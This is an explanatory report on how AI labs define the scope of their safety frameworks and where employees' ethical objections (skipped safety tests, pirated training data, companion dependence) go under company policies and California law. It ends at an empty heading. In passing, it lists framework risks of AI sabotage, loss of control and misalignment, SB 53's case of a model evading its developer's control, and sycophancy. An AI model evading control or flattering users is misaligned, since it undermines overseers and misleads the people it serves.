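# How AI Labs Handle Ethical Objections Outside Their Official Safety Scope

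## What do labs officially count as safety, and which objections fall outside it?

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). All five publish safety frameworks, documents in which they state which severe risks they test their models for and what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Most of these risks are catastrophic, meaning they could cause mass death or comparable damage, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

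People at these companies also object to things the frameworks leave out. They may believe that the company took its training data unlawfully, that a product harms its users, or that the company should not sell to armed forces. Whether a lab treats such an objection like a warning about biological weapons depends first on how it defines "safety", and the labs do not all define it the same way.

### How a safety framework works

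METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a good framework into four parts. First, the company identifies risks and works out how each could lead to harm. Second, it decides how much risk it will accept and uses that to set paired measurements, so that if a model's test results reach a certain level, safeguards of a certain strength must be in place. Third, it puts safeguards in place, such as filters on what the model will answer and protection against theft of the model. Fourth, it settles who makes these decisions and who checks them. A company that cannot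 supply the required safeguards should stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, for example, sets a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises measures including automated filters, access controls and a continuing search for ways around them.

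Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Even employees whose concerns fall inside a framework therefore have a weaker commitment to rely on than they might expect.

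### What the current frameworks cover

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies twice a year with a panel of outside experts. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the companies' frameworks using evidence up to 3 June, and parts of the comparison are already out of date. The Institute graded Anthropic on version 3.2 of the RSP, but version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It graded xAI on a framework from August 2025, but a new one (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June. For OpenAI, the comparison lists only the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), although OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. For Google and Meta, the Institute used the current versions of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it summarises on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), a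 web page about its safety practices.

| Lab | Document | Risks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
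| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
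| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological threats; cybersecurity; loss of control |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

"Misaligned" here describes an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Every row includes chemical and biological weapons, but none includes copyright, privacy, discrimination, users' emotional dependence or sales to armed forces.

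### Scope as a choice

Anthropic's two documents list different risks, which shows that the lists reflect choices. The Future of Life Institute notes that the RSP excludes cyber offence, and the Institute's list of RSP risks doesn't include harmful manipulation either. Version 3.4 of the RSP also omits both. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers both, though Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the framework in December 2025, and the Institute marks it as new in the March 2026 version.

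Anthropic says the two documents serve different purposes. The RSP is its voluntary policy, which it wants to keep focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, while the Compliance Framework exists to satisfy regulators. Their thresholds also differ greatly. In the RSP, "catastrophic" refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The Compliance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage, the same figures as in state law. A cyberattack that killed nobody but caused two billion dollars of damage would count under the Compliance Framework and almost certainly not under the RSP.

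OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion, meaning a model's power to change what people believe or do. The April 2025 revision dropped this category. OpenAI left persuasion to its rules for users, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigations of misuse after release. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole split safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, criticized the revision and described key risk areas as "downgraded and excluded".

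Thirteen months later, OpenAI included a related risk, harmful manipulation, in its document for regulators, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no graded danger tiers for it, though it does for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release suits such misuse better than testing before release. That seems fair for influence campaigns, which can be observed in use but not in a laboratory. But OpenAI then states no test result that would lead it to hold back a model because of this risk. OpenAI (2026) also still describes the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for harmful manipulation, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

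xAI's scope also grew. In August 2025 the company discussed two major categories, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). Its June 2026 framework has four risk domains, the same four that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess. The second documents at Anthropic and OpenAI also include those four. Regulation seems to explain this convergence better than any discovery about which dangers are worst.

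The frameworks offer little help to staff who want a new risk added, although a lab could in principle add one because they pressed for it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, since they tend to work from fixed categories. Google has committed to keep assessing whether other domains could produce severe harm, and xAI makes a similar statement. But many ethical objections are about something other than the severe harm both companies are looking for.

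### Objections outside the scope

These objections fall into three broad kinds: legality, data ethics and social harm.

An objection about legality claims that the company is breaking a law, such as one on employment, competition, or export controls. The objector can point to a rule, and an investigator can in principle find out whether anyone broke it.

Data ethics concerns consent, privacy and copyright, including whose words, pictures and conversations went into a model and whether those people agreed. Only some of the conduct at issue is illegal, and people who think the company should have asked first may still object after a lawyer has cleared it.

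Social harm is the harm a product does to its users or to society once people have it. This category includes disputed uses such as surveillance and weapons targeting, because the dispute is often about whether the company should serve a customer it can legally serve. Much of this is lawful harm, which breaks neither the law nor company policy, so the objector has no breach to report.

The kinds overlap, and an objection can move from one to another. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. An employee might have raised this as a worry about product design, and it is now a legal claim. Some objections also come close to the official scope. Anthropic's threshold for automated research lists weapons development among the fields in which fast progress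 could threaten international security, so a researcher uneasy about military work might be able to base an objection on the RSP.

A lab with a narrow safety framework may still care about other risks. Anthropic writes of catastrophic risks that "they are not the only risks we consider important", and refers readers to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for its customers, and to its research on societal impacts. Google likewise leaves other risks to its wider responsibility and safety practices. This division is defensible, because tests for weapons knowledge have little in common with decisions about copyright, and a framework meant to cover every harm might cover none of them well.

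The labs also use "safety" in the wider sense. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic includes child safety, election integrity and discrimination among the risks it studies, and it mentions research on the emotional impacts of AI. OpenAI's response plan for "AI safety incidents" covers more than the incidents it must report by law. So an employee whose company policy allows her to raise "safety concerns" cannot tell from the phrase alone whether it includes hers.

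### Three sample concerns

Suppose an employee who tests models discovers that the lab skipped a test its safety framework requires. Call this concern A. It falls clearly inside the official scope, even when the lapse is small. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website an October 2024 account of its own small lapses under the RSP. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the risk was minimal.

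Concern B comes from an engineer who finds that the training set contains books from a pirate library, a website that distributes copies without permission from authors or publishers. This objection concerns both legality and data ethics. The frameworks do not cover it, and neither does the intellectual property passage on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which mainly discusses customers' rights over their inputs and Claude's outputs, and how the company's web crawler respects signals from site owners.

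In concern C, a researcher sees that a companion feature, a chatbot persona that offers friendship or romance, is making lonely users dependent on it. The feature is lawful and breaks no company policy. The concern resembles the "harmful manipulation" that several frameworks now list, but OpenAI's examples are coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion, and Google and xAI both write of misuse that could result in large-scale harm. Nobody is misusing the companion, which works as the company intended. xAI trains its models against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which is surely part of what makes a companion hard to leave. But it does so to reduce the risk of losing control over AI.

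Meta's test for which risks to consider helps explain why B and C fall outside its official safety scope. According to the Future of Life Institute, a risk must be plausible, catastrophic, "net-new" (not currently possible without general-purpose AI) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Book piracy is much older than AI, so it isn't net-new. Dependence builds gradually, one user at a time, and a company can change or withdraw the feature. A harm can be common and well documented and still fail this test.

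### Five questions about a route

After someone raises a concern, certain people at the company receive it, examine it, decide on it and perhaps tell someone above them. We can compare this process at A, B and C by asking five questions.

1. Who receives the concern? An executive whose job is to oversee the safety framework will hear it differently from a manager whose own product is at issue.
2. Must anyone investigate? A formal investigation is fact-finding that ends in a judgement on whether somebody broke a law or policy. A and B lend themselves to that. C does not, and without some other duty to examine it, it may end as a conversation.
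3. Who decides? This is a live question even for catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.
4. Does the board hear of it? Directors can overrule executives, but only on matters that reach them.
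5. What protects the person who spoke? Protection against retaliation, meaning adverse treatment because of the concern, may come from a statute, a contract or a company policy. Each has its own definition of the concerns that qualify, and a person may learn only afterwards that hers did not.

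## Where do the labs' written policies send each kind of concern?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on raising concerns about AI, though Anthropic's covers only breaches of its RSP. Google, Meta and xAI have published less. For them the best evidence is Google's and Meta's codes of conduct and all three companies' answers to Future of Life Institute surveys. These documents show roughly where each lab would send a skipped safety test (concern A), pirated books in the training data (concern B) and a companion feature that makes lonely users dependent on it (concern C).

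| Lab | A: skipped safety test | B: pirated training data | C: dependence on a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Review by the Compliance team, or formal investigation if the breach was intentional | Formal investigation | Review by the Compliance team |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal policy, unpublished | Perhaps a forum for safety suggestions |
| Google | Internal policies, unpublished | Code of conduct and internal policies | Perhaps the internal policies |
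| Meta | Protocol for catastrophic risk, still in development in spring 2026 | Internal policy, summarised in the code of conduct | Perhaps the internal policy |
| xAI | None, unless the lapse breaks a law | Manager, human resources or legal department | None |

The policies cover concern B best, because every lab accepts reports of lawbreaking. Anthropic has the clearest route for concern A. Only OpenAI has a published procedure that plainly covers concern C, though OpenAI does not consider it an investigation.

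### One hotline and two tracks at OpenAI

OpenAI's (2026) *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI states that the policy applies equally to concerns about workplace conduct, business practices and the "safety or societal ..." of its technology. People can report any of these concerns to the Integrity Line, a hotline managed by the Compliance team, and can exchange messages with the company while staying anonymous. The next steps depend on whether the concern is about "Misconduct" or is an "AI Safety Concern".

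Misconduct is conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or an OpenAI policy, or that endangers health and safety in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and, if the allegation is credible, gives the case to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy, then takes the findings to the appropriate manager to decide the outcome and any discipline. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may notify its board's Audit Committee.

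OpenAI defines an AI Safety Concern as any good-faith concern that its products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include biased outputs, features that could enable fraud, and gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The company prefers staff to raise these concerns during ordinary work, such as in research discussions or launch meetings. But anyone who feels uncomfortable doing so, or thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

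Compliance then consults experts on the subject and checks whether the right people made the decision, or are making it, with sufficient information, rather than whether anyone broke a rule. It may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision in which the appropriate people took part, or it may take the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline for acknowledging the concern or finishing the review.

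OpenAI's promise of no retaliation is the same on both tracks, and it covers anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs further attention. Its definition of retaliation excludes honest feedback and performance management, which leaves room for dispute when a manager criticises the work of someone who has recently complained.

Concern C easily meets the definition of an AI Safety Concern, since the lonely users are customers whom the product could harm. OpenAI defines safety much more broadly here than in its Preparedness Framework. But if the executive in charge of the companion saw the data on dependence, weighed it against the comfort and revenue the feature brings, and launched it anyway, Compliance could find that the right person had decided on sufficient information. The review would then end, even if the reviewers thought the decision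 was bad. If the data never reached that executive, the reviewers would have something to correct. So the procedure can help a researcher who knows something the decision-makers don't, but it offers little to one who objects to a decision they made knowing the facts.

Concern A is harder to place because the track depends on why somebody skipped the test. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an AI Safety Concern, so a skipped test would seem to get a review, but it also counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who finds a gap in the records may not know whether a colleague forgot the test or a manager ordered it skipped. Compliance can at least look into that if she reports the gap there directly, but if she follows OpenAI's advice and uses normal business channels, she may end up telling the manager who gave the order.

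Violations of OpenAI's other policies don't have to be intentional to count as misconduct. Its list of misconduct includes improper handling of customer data, for example, whether deliberate or not. An accidental privacy lapse can therefore lead to an investigation, while an accidental lapse under the safety framework apparently leads to a review.

An engineer who reports pirated books, as in concern B, is alleging a breach of law, so the report is a misconduct report. OpenAI's examples of misconduct don't mention copyright, and the theft example covers OpenAI's own documents, money and property. But the list is open-ended, and OpenAI asks people to report even when they are unsure whether something qualifies.

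If the company's lawyers considered the use of the books lawful, Compliance might decide that the engineer had made no credible allegation of a legal violation. She could still believe that OpenAI should have asked the authors, but that belief doesn't fit the definition of an AI Safety Concern well, because it is about how the company obtained the books and not about what its models might do. Her best argument might be that OpenAI lists "weaknesses in data governance" among its examples. She would have firmer protection in the European Union, where the policy covers good-faith reports about possible breaches of EU law even when it is uncertain how the law applies.

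### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In the October 2024 version of its policy, OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but said that objections to "business or policy decisions", including research plans, the product roadmap and launches, should go to the teams responsible for the subject. A researcher worried about a companion feature could have had her concern sent back to the people building it. Since January 2026, Compliance can examine such a concern and escalate it, which is a real improvement for concern C.

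The change did less for concern A. In 2024 OpenAI's list of things to report included violations of company policies on safe AI development and testing, and did not require that they be intentional. But OpenAI described its investigators' work as covering breaches of law, regulation or the Employee Handbook, so an employee could not be sure that it covered a breach of the safety framework. The newer policy resolves some of that doubt by putting most such breaches on the track that has no investigation.

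The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports insiders at AI companies, assessed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy with a group of lawyers, scholars and whistleblower advocates. AIWI objected that the policy did not make clear what would trigger an independent investigation, and that it gave a large role to the Legal team, whose main duty is to protect the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly meets eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had sent OpenAI, although OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI sent them.

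AIWI calls OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. It welcomes the central role of Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines. But it presents the deadlines as applying to the whole policy, when OpenAI includes them only in the section on misconduct.

AIWI also lists the remaining gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from the company's executives. It gives people who disagree with an outcome no way to appeal and no direct way to reach the Safety and Security Committee. It does not commit to the monthly updates that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires for some reports. Its promise not to retaliate may add little legal protection beyond existing statutes, because American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so managers can dismiss them for almost any reason.

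The lack of an appeal is worst for concern C, because if Compliance wrongly concludes that the right people decided about a lawful product, nobody outside the company has an obvious reason to look again. By contrast, a court or regulator may one day disagree with an OpenAI investigator who wrongly concludes that nobody broke the law.

### OpenAI's case for review

OpenAI wants the teams doing the work to discuss safety concerns first, arguing that people often need a lot of context to evaluate them. It says it cannot resolve every concern to the employee's satisfaction because such concerns "can be subject to good faith disagreements". It asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If they did, in OpenAI's view, disagreement alone does not mean something went wrong.

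This is a good argument for concern C. Whether a companion comforts more people than it traps depends partly on evidence and partly on values, and an investigator could not settle it by interviewing the product team. An investigator looking for a breach would find none and close the case. The researcher would be better off with a review, which at least gives her a chance to show her evidence to someone who can change the product.

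The argument is much weaker for concern A. People can disagree in good faith about whether a test was worth running, but it is usually a matter of fact whether the framework required the test and whether anyone ran it. The need for context is a reason to consult experts, which Compliance does, but it doesn't explain why someone who reports an expenses fraud is promised an acknowledgement in two business days while someone who reports a danger to the public is promised nothing of the kind.

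OpenAI also limits what people can do if they are dissatisfied with the review. They can report to government agencies without telling the company first, but their confidentiality agreements prohibit them from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished revealing trade secrets from raising concerns, and justified the restriction by saying that its technology has implications for national security. The restriction may be particularly hard to work around for a researcher with concern C, because an agency may have no rule to enforce against a lawful feature, and the internal data that would persuade a journalist could well be a trade secret.

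### Anthropic's separate route for its safety framework

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), people can report these through NAVEX, an outside tool that allows anonymous reports. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer's own behaviour. Outside organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to use this channel.

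Anthropic released an updated version to its staff in February 2026 and later made it public. It told the Future of Life Institute that the update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help people with concern A, who may have noticed that a test is missing but not be sure the RSP required it.

No other lab has published as clear a route for concern A. The employee knows which officer will receive the report, and that officer understands the RSP well enough to see why the test matters. But the same officer oversees the RSP, so a serious lapse may reflect badly on the person judging it. Sending reports about the officer to the president deals with personal wrongdoing, but it probably doesn't help in the more common case where a test was missed because the officer's arrangements were poor.

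The policy is narrow even on catastrophic risk. A team that skipped a cyber test required only by the Frontier Compliance Framework would not have breached the RSP, so an employee who wanted to report the skipped test would apparently need to use another channel.

She would also have to look elsewhere for concern B. Anthropic told the Institute that it also has an internal whistleblowing policy, which broadly covers potential violations of law, company policies and "our standards". Because the company has not published it, outsiders don't know who would receive a report about pirated books, who would investigate it or when the board would hear of it. Anthropic's employees can read the policy, and it may be good, but an author whose books ended up in the training data cannot tell whether a complaint from inside the company would have had any effect. AIWI said it would ask Anthropic how the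 published and unpublished policies fit together.

Concern C might belong in neither. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes three channels for concerns related to AI safety: an emergency system for incidents of potentially harmful use, the anonymous channel for RSP violations, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. A companion that works as intended is not an emergency or an RSP violation, so the researcher would be left with the forum. She could propose, for example, that the companion encourage users to see their friends or stop pleading with them when they try to leave. Anthropic says its channels have confidentiality protections, but it does not say that anyone must examine or reply to a suggestion. If the company has an internal standard on users' wellbeing, she might also use the unpublished policy to argue that the feature fails that standard.

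AIWI credited Anthropic for promising to monitor compliance with its published policy through internal and external reviews, which AIWI believed no frontier lab had publicly done before. It was less sure about Anthropic's statement that the law protects employees from retaliation when they raise RSP concerns internally. AIWI wanted to know which law Anthropic meant, a question that someone with concern C would have even more reason to ask.

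### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's Code of Conduct sets out channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, and the company also has several internal policies. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google said it covers breaches of the law and of its safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading statements about what its AI can do. It said it also covers credible safety concerns that may not break any specific policy.

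Google said it acknowledges a report within seven days and, like OpenAI, gives an update within 30 days. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within two business days. Unlike OpenAI, Google also sets a 90-day deadline for the final outcome. If Google misses a deadline, the person who made the report can take the matter further inside the company or to outside parties such as regulators. In 2026 Google told the Institute that nothing had changed.

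On this account, Google has a solid procedure for concerns A and B. Concern C could qualify as a safety concern that breaks no policy, but the survey's only example of such a concern was loss of control over AI. Without the internal policies, we cannot know whether Google would treat a user's dependence on a chatbot as a safety matter or a product decision.

Meta gives staff its full Whistleblower and Complaint Policy and publishes a summary in its Code of Conduct. When the Institute asked why the full policy was private, Meta pointed to the summary and gave no reason. Meta is also developing a protocol for reports of noncompliance with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and of specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. People will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer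 and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

Meta's plan is worded much like SB 53, so the law probably prompted it. The protocol would send concern A to some of the company's most senior AI staff. It would not cover concern C or a concern about pirated books, because neither meets Meta's test for catastrophic risks. Both would remain under the general policy, so Meta is moving towards an arrangement like Anthropic's, with a special route for concerns about its safety framework and a less visible one for everything else.

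xAI reported the narrowest policy. Of the five kinds of concern in the 2025 survey, it selected only violations of laws and regulations. Staff can report these to a manager, human resources, the legal department or a public authority. xAI allows anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the person's identity. It sets no deadlines, and it does not list any particular forms of retaliation that it prohibits. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

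If those answers still hold, an xAI engineer can report pirated books under the company's policy, but a colleague who discovers a skipped safety test can report it only if skipping it was illegal. SB 53 may have narrowed this gap by making some safety lapses illegal. xAI is still an exception, because an objection outside the official safety scope can have a better route there than one inside it, as long as the objection is about lawbreaking.

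### How much the AI Safety Index can tell us

In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's whistleblowing arrangements 5.7 out of 10, Google's 5.6, OpenAI's 5.4, Meta's 4.7 and xAI's 1.0. It based these scores on 29 items, each rated from 0 to 10. Most of the items came from an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and the institute added some about AI.

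The items fall into five equally weighted groups: reporting channels, protections, investigations, oversight of the system and provisions specific to AI. The Institute gave a zero where it found no information, so a company can lose points for secrecy as well as for a poor policy. It rated OpenAI and Anthropic on their published policies, but Google on its survey answers and xAI on its 2025 answers.

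The differences among the top three companies are too small to mean much, though their larger lead over xAI is more informative. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy states that the Integrity Line provides it. A ten on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6, level with Google. Google received zero for acknowledging reports within seven days and two for giving feedback within three months, even though it had told the Institute that it does both. Full marks on those two items would put Google in first place.

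The companies' shared weaknesses may also be more informative than their ranking. None of the nine companies in the Index scored above zero for measuring how well its reporting system works, or for having an independent body certify it. None commits to watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. OpenAI comes closest, checking 30 to 45 days after certain cases close, mainly those about harassment, discrimination or retaliation.

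The scores are of little use for concern C. The four items specific to AI make up a fifth of the total and cover breaches of safety frameworks, reports to outside AI safety bodies, deception of regulators or evaluators, and poor risk management. Anthropic got full marks on all four. Only one of the 29 items, worth a fortieth of the total, rates how broad and clear the range of reportable concerns is. OpenAI scored ten on it, and Anthropic and xAI each scored seven. xAI's score is hard to reconcile with its policy, which covers only lawbreaking.

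The survey behind the Index has a similar gap. Its question about which concerns a policy covers offered the same five options in 2025 and 2026. None mentioned harm to users or society, consent, privacy or copyright, although the option for violations of law would cover breaches of privacy or copyright law. A company could select all five even if it had nowhere to send an objection about users' dependence. In 2026, Anthropic and Meta selected all five. OpenAI, whose policy explicitly mentions harm to society, selected four because it did not claim to cover misleading communications about AI.

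The survey also asked whether employment or severance agreements could deter people from disclosing risks. Anthropic said its agreements contain no such restrictions. OpenAI and Google said theirs can limit public disclosure but not reports inside the company or to regulators. OpenAI added that it uses non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, only in certain mutual agreements. These exceptions are more useful to someone who can show a regulator a broken rule than to someone reporting a lawful harm, for whom the public may be the only outside audience.

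### The campaign for publication

In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign, which more than 35 organisations, academics and former AI company employees have signed. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, argues that insiders may be the first to see a danger and that outsiders can't tell whether a company's reporting channels are safe to use until it publishes its policy. AIWI points out that firms such as Heineken and the chip equipment maker ASML already publish theirs, and that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets.

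AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One survey respondent said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on the internal process. AIWI does not say how many people it spoke to, and people willing to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may trust their employers less than most. But it is easy to believe that employees find it uncomfortable to ask about the policy, and they would not need to ask if it were published. Publication would help most with concerns like B and C, where an employee has to find out whether the policy covers her objection before deciding whether to raise it.

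AIWI counts publishing the policy as only Level 1. Level 2 also requires publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people left after making one. AIWI cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. No AI company has reached Level 2 in AIWI's table. If OpenAI published such figures separately for misconduct and AI safety, readers could see how often a safety review changes anything and how often it ends with a finding that the right people had already decided.

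AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern, even at a company with a good policy. It reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first gone to their employer. Most people go to their employer first, including about three-quarters of those who won awards from the Commission's whistleblower programme, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. AIWI's stronger argument is that a company's promise not to retaliate does not normally give employees a right they can enforce in court, so a person who suffers for raising a concern may have to rely on whatever protection the law provides.

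## Which objections does the law protect?

Most American employees work at will, so those who raise concerns depend heavily on whistleblower statutes. These statutes differ in whom they protect, what a person may report and who may receive the report. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, they give fairly good protection to people who report a skipped safety test (concern A) or pirated training data (concern B), but almost none to a researcher who objects to a lawful companion feature that makes lonely users dependent on it (concern C). She would have somewhat more protection in New York, Illinois or Europe.

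### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Since 1 January 2026, it has also protected certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, but she is still protected if it turns out to be wrong.

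The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
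- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which leaves out many objections to military use.

Only a "covered employee" can use these provisions, meaning someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone. Someone who tests models for bioweapons knowledge would qualify. A data engineer or product designer probably would not, even if she found evidence of the same danger. The definition does not mention contractors.

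The employee can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not protect her if she goes to a journalist.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for these two kinds of report. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. California law therefore guarantees that the board will hear about this narrow class of concerns, whereas no lab's published policy guarantees that it will hear about concern C.

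If the company punishes a covered employee, she must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. She can recover legal fees and ask a court for an immediate order. California already applied the same burden of proof to ordinary whistleblower cases, so the law mainly adds the anonymous channel and protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

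Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel, the protection for internal reports and the duty to post notices of employees' rights, but thought the law did not go far enough. Better evidence on how the law works should come from January 2027, when the Attorney General must start publishing an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees, with identifying details removed.

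### Concerns A, B and C in California

Under SB 53, concern A is an allegation of lawbreaking. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so skipping a test that the framework requires can breach state law even if it endangers nobody. A covered employee can report the skipped test under SB 53, and colleagues who aren't covered can use the general whistleblower law, which still applies to them.

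Anthropic has two frameworks, and an employee who wants to report a skipped test needs to know first which one requires it. If only the voluntary RSP does, she may have no statutory protection unless the lapse creates a catastrophic danger or the company misled the public about it. If only the Frontier Compliance Framework does, she has statutory protection, but Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy does not cover her.

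The general law is the California Legislature's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer is violating a statute or regulation and reports this to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. An employer who retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies.

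Concern B fits this law well, since copyright infringement violates a federal statute. If the company's lawyers have told the engineer that copying the books was fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, she has less cause to believe the company broke the law. She does not have to prove the lawyers wrong, though, and reasonable people can disagree while courts are still deciding how copyright applies to AI training.

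She takes a bigger risk if she refuses to download the books. Section 1102.5 protects a refusal to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, and this clause contains no mention of reasonable cause. If a court later found the copying lawful, the law might protect her complaint about the work but not her refusal to do it.

Section 1102.5 also lets employers act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, which may well include the contents of a training set. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act offers some protection by granting immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

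Neither California statute protects the researcher with concern C. Dependence on a companion doesn't involve weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and the feature breaks no law, even if it isolates people. Her best option is to find a legal duty that the company has neglected. For example, California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. If she reported that the company lacked that protocol, she would be reporting a violation of the law.

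### New York and Illinois

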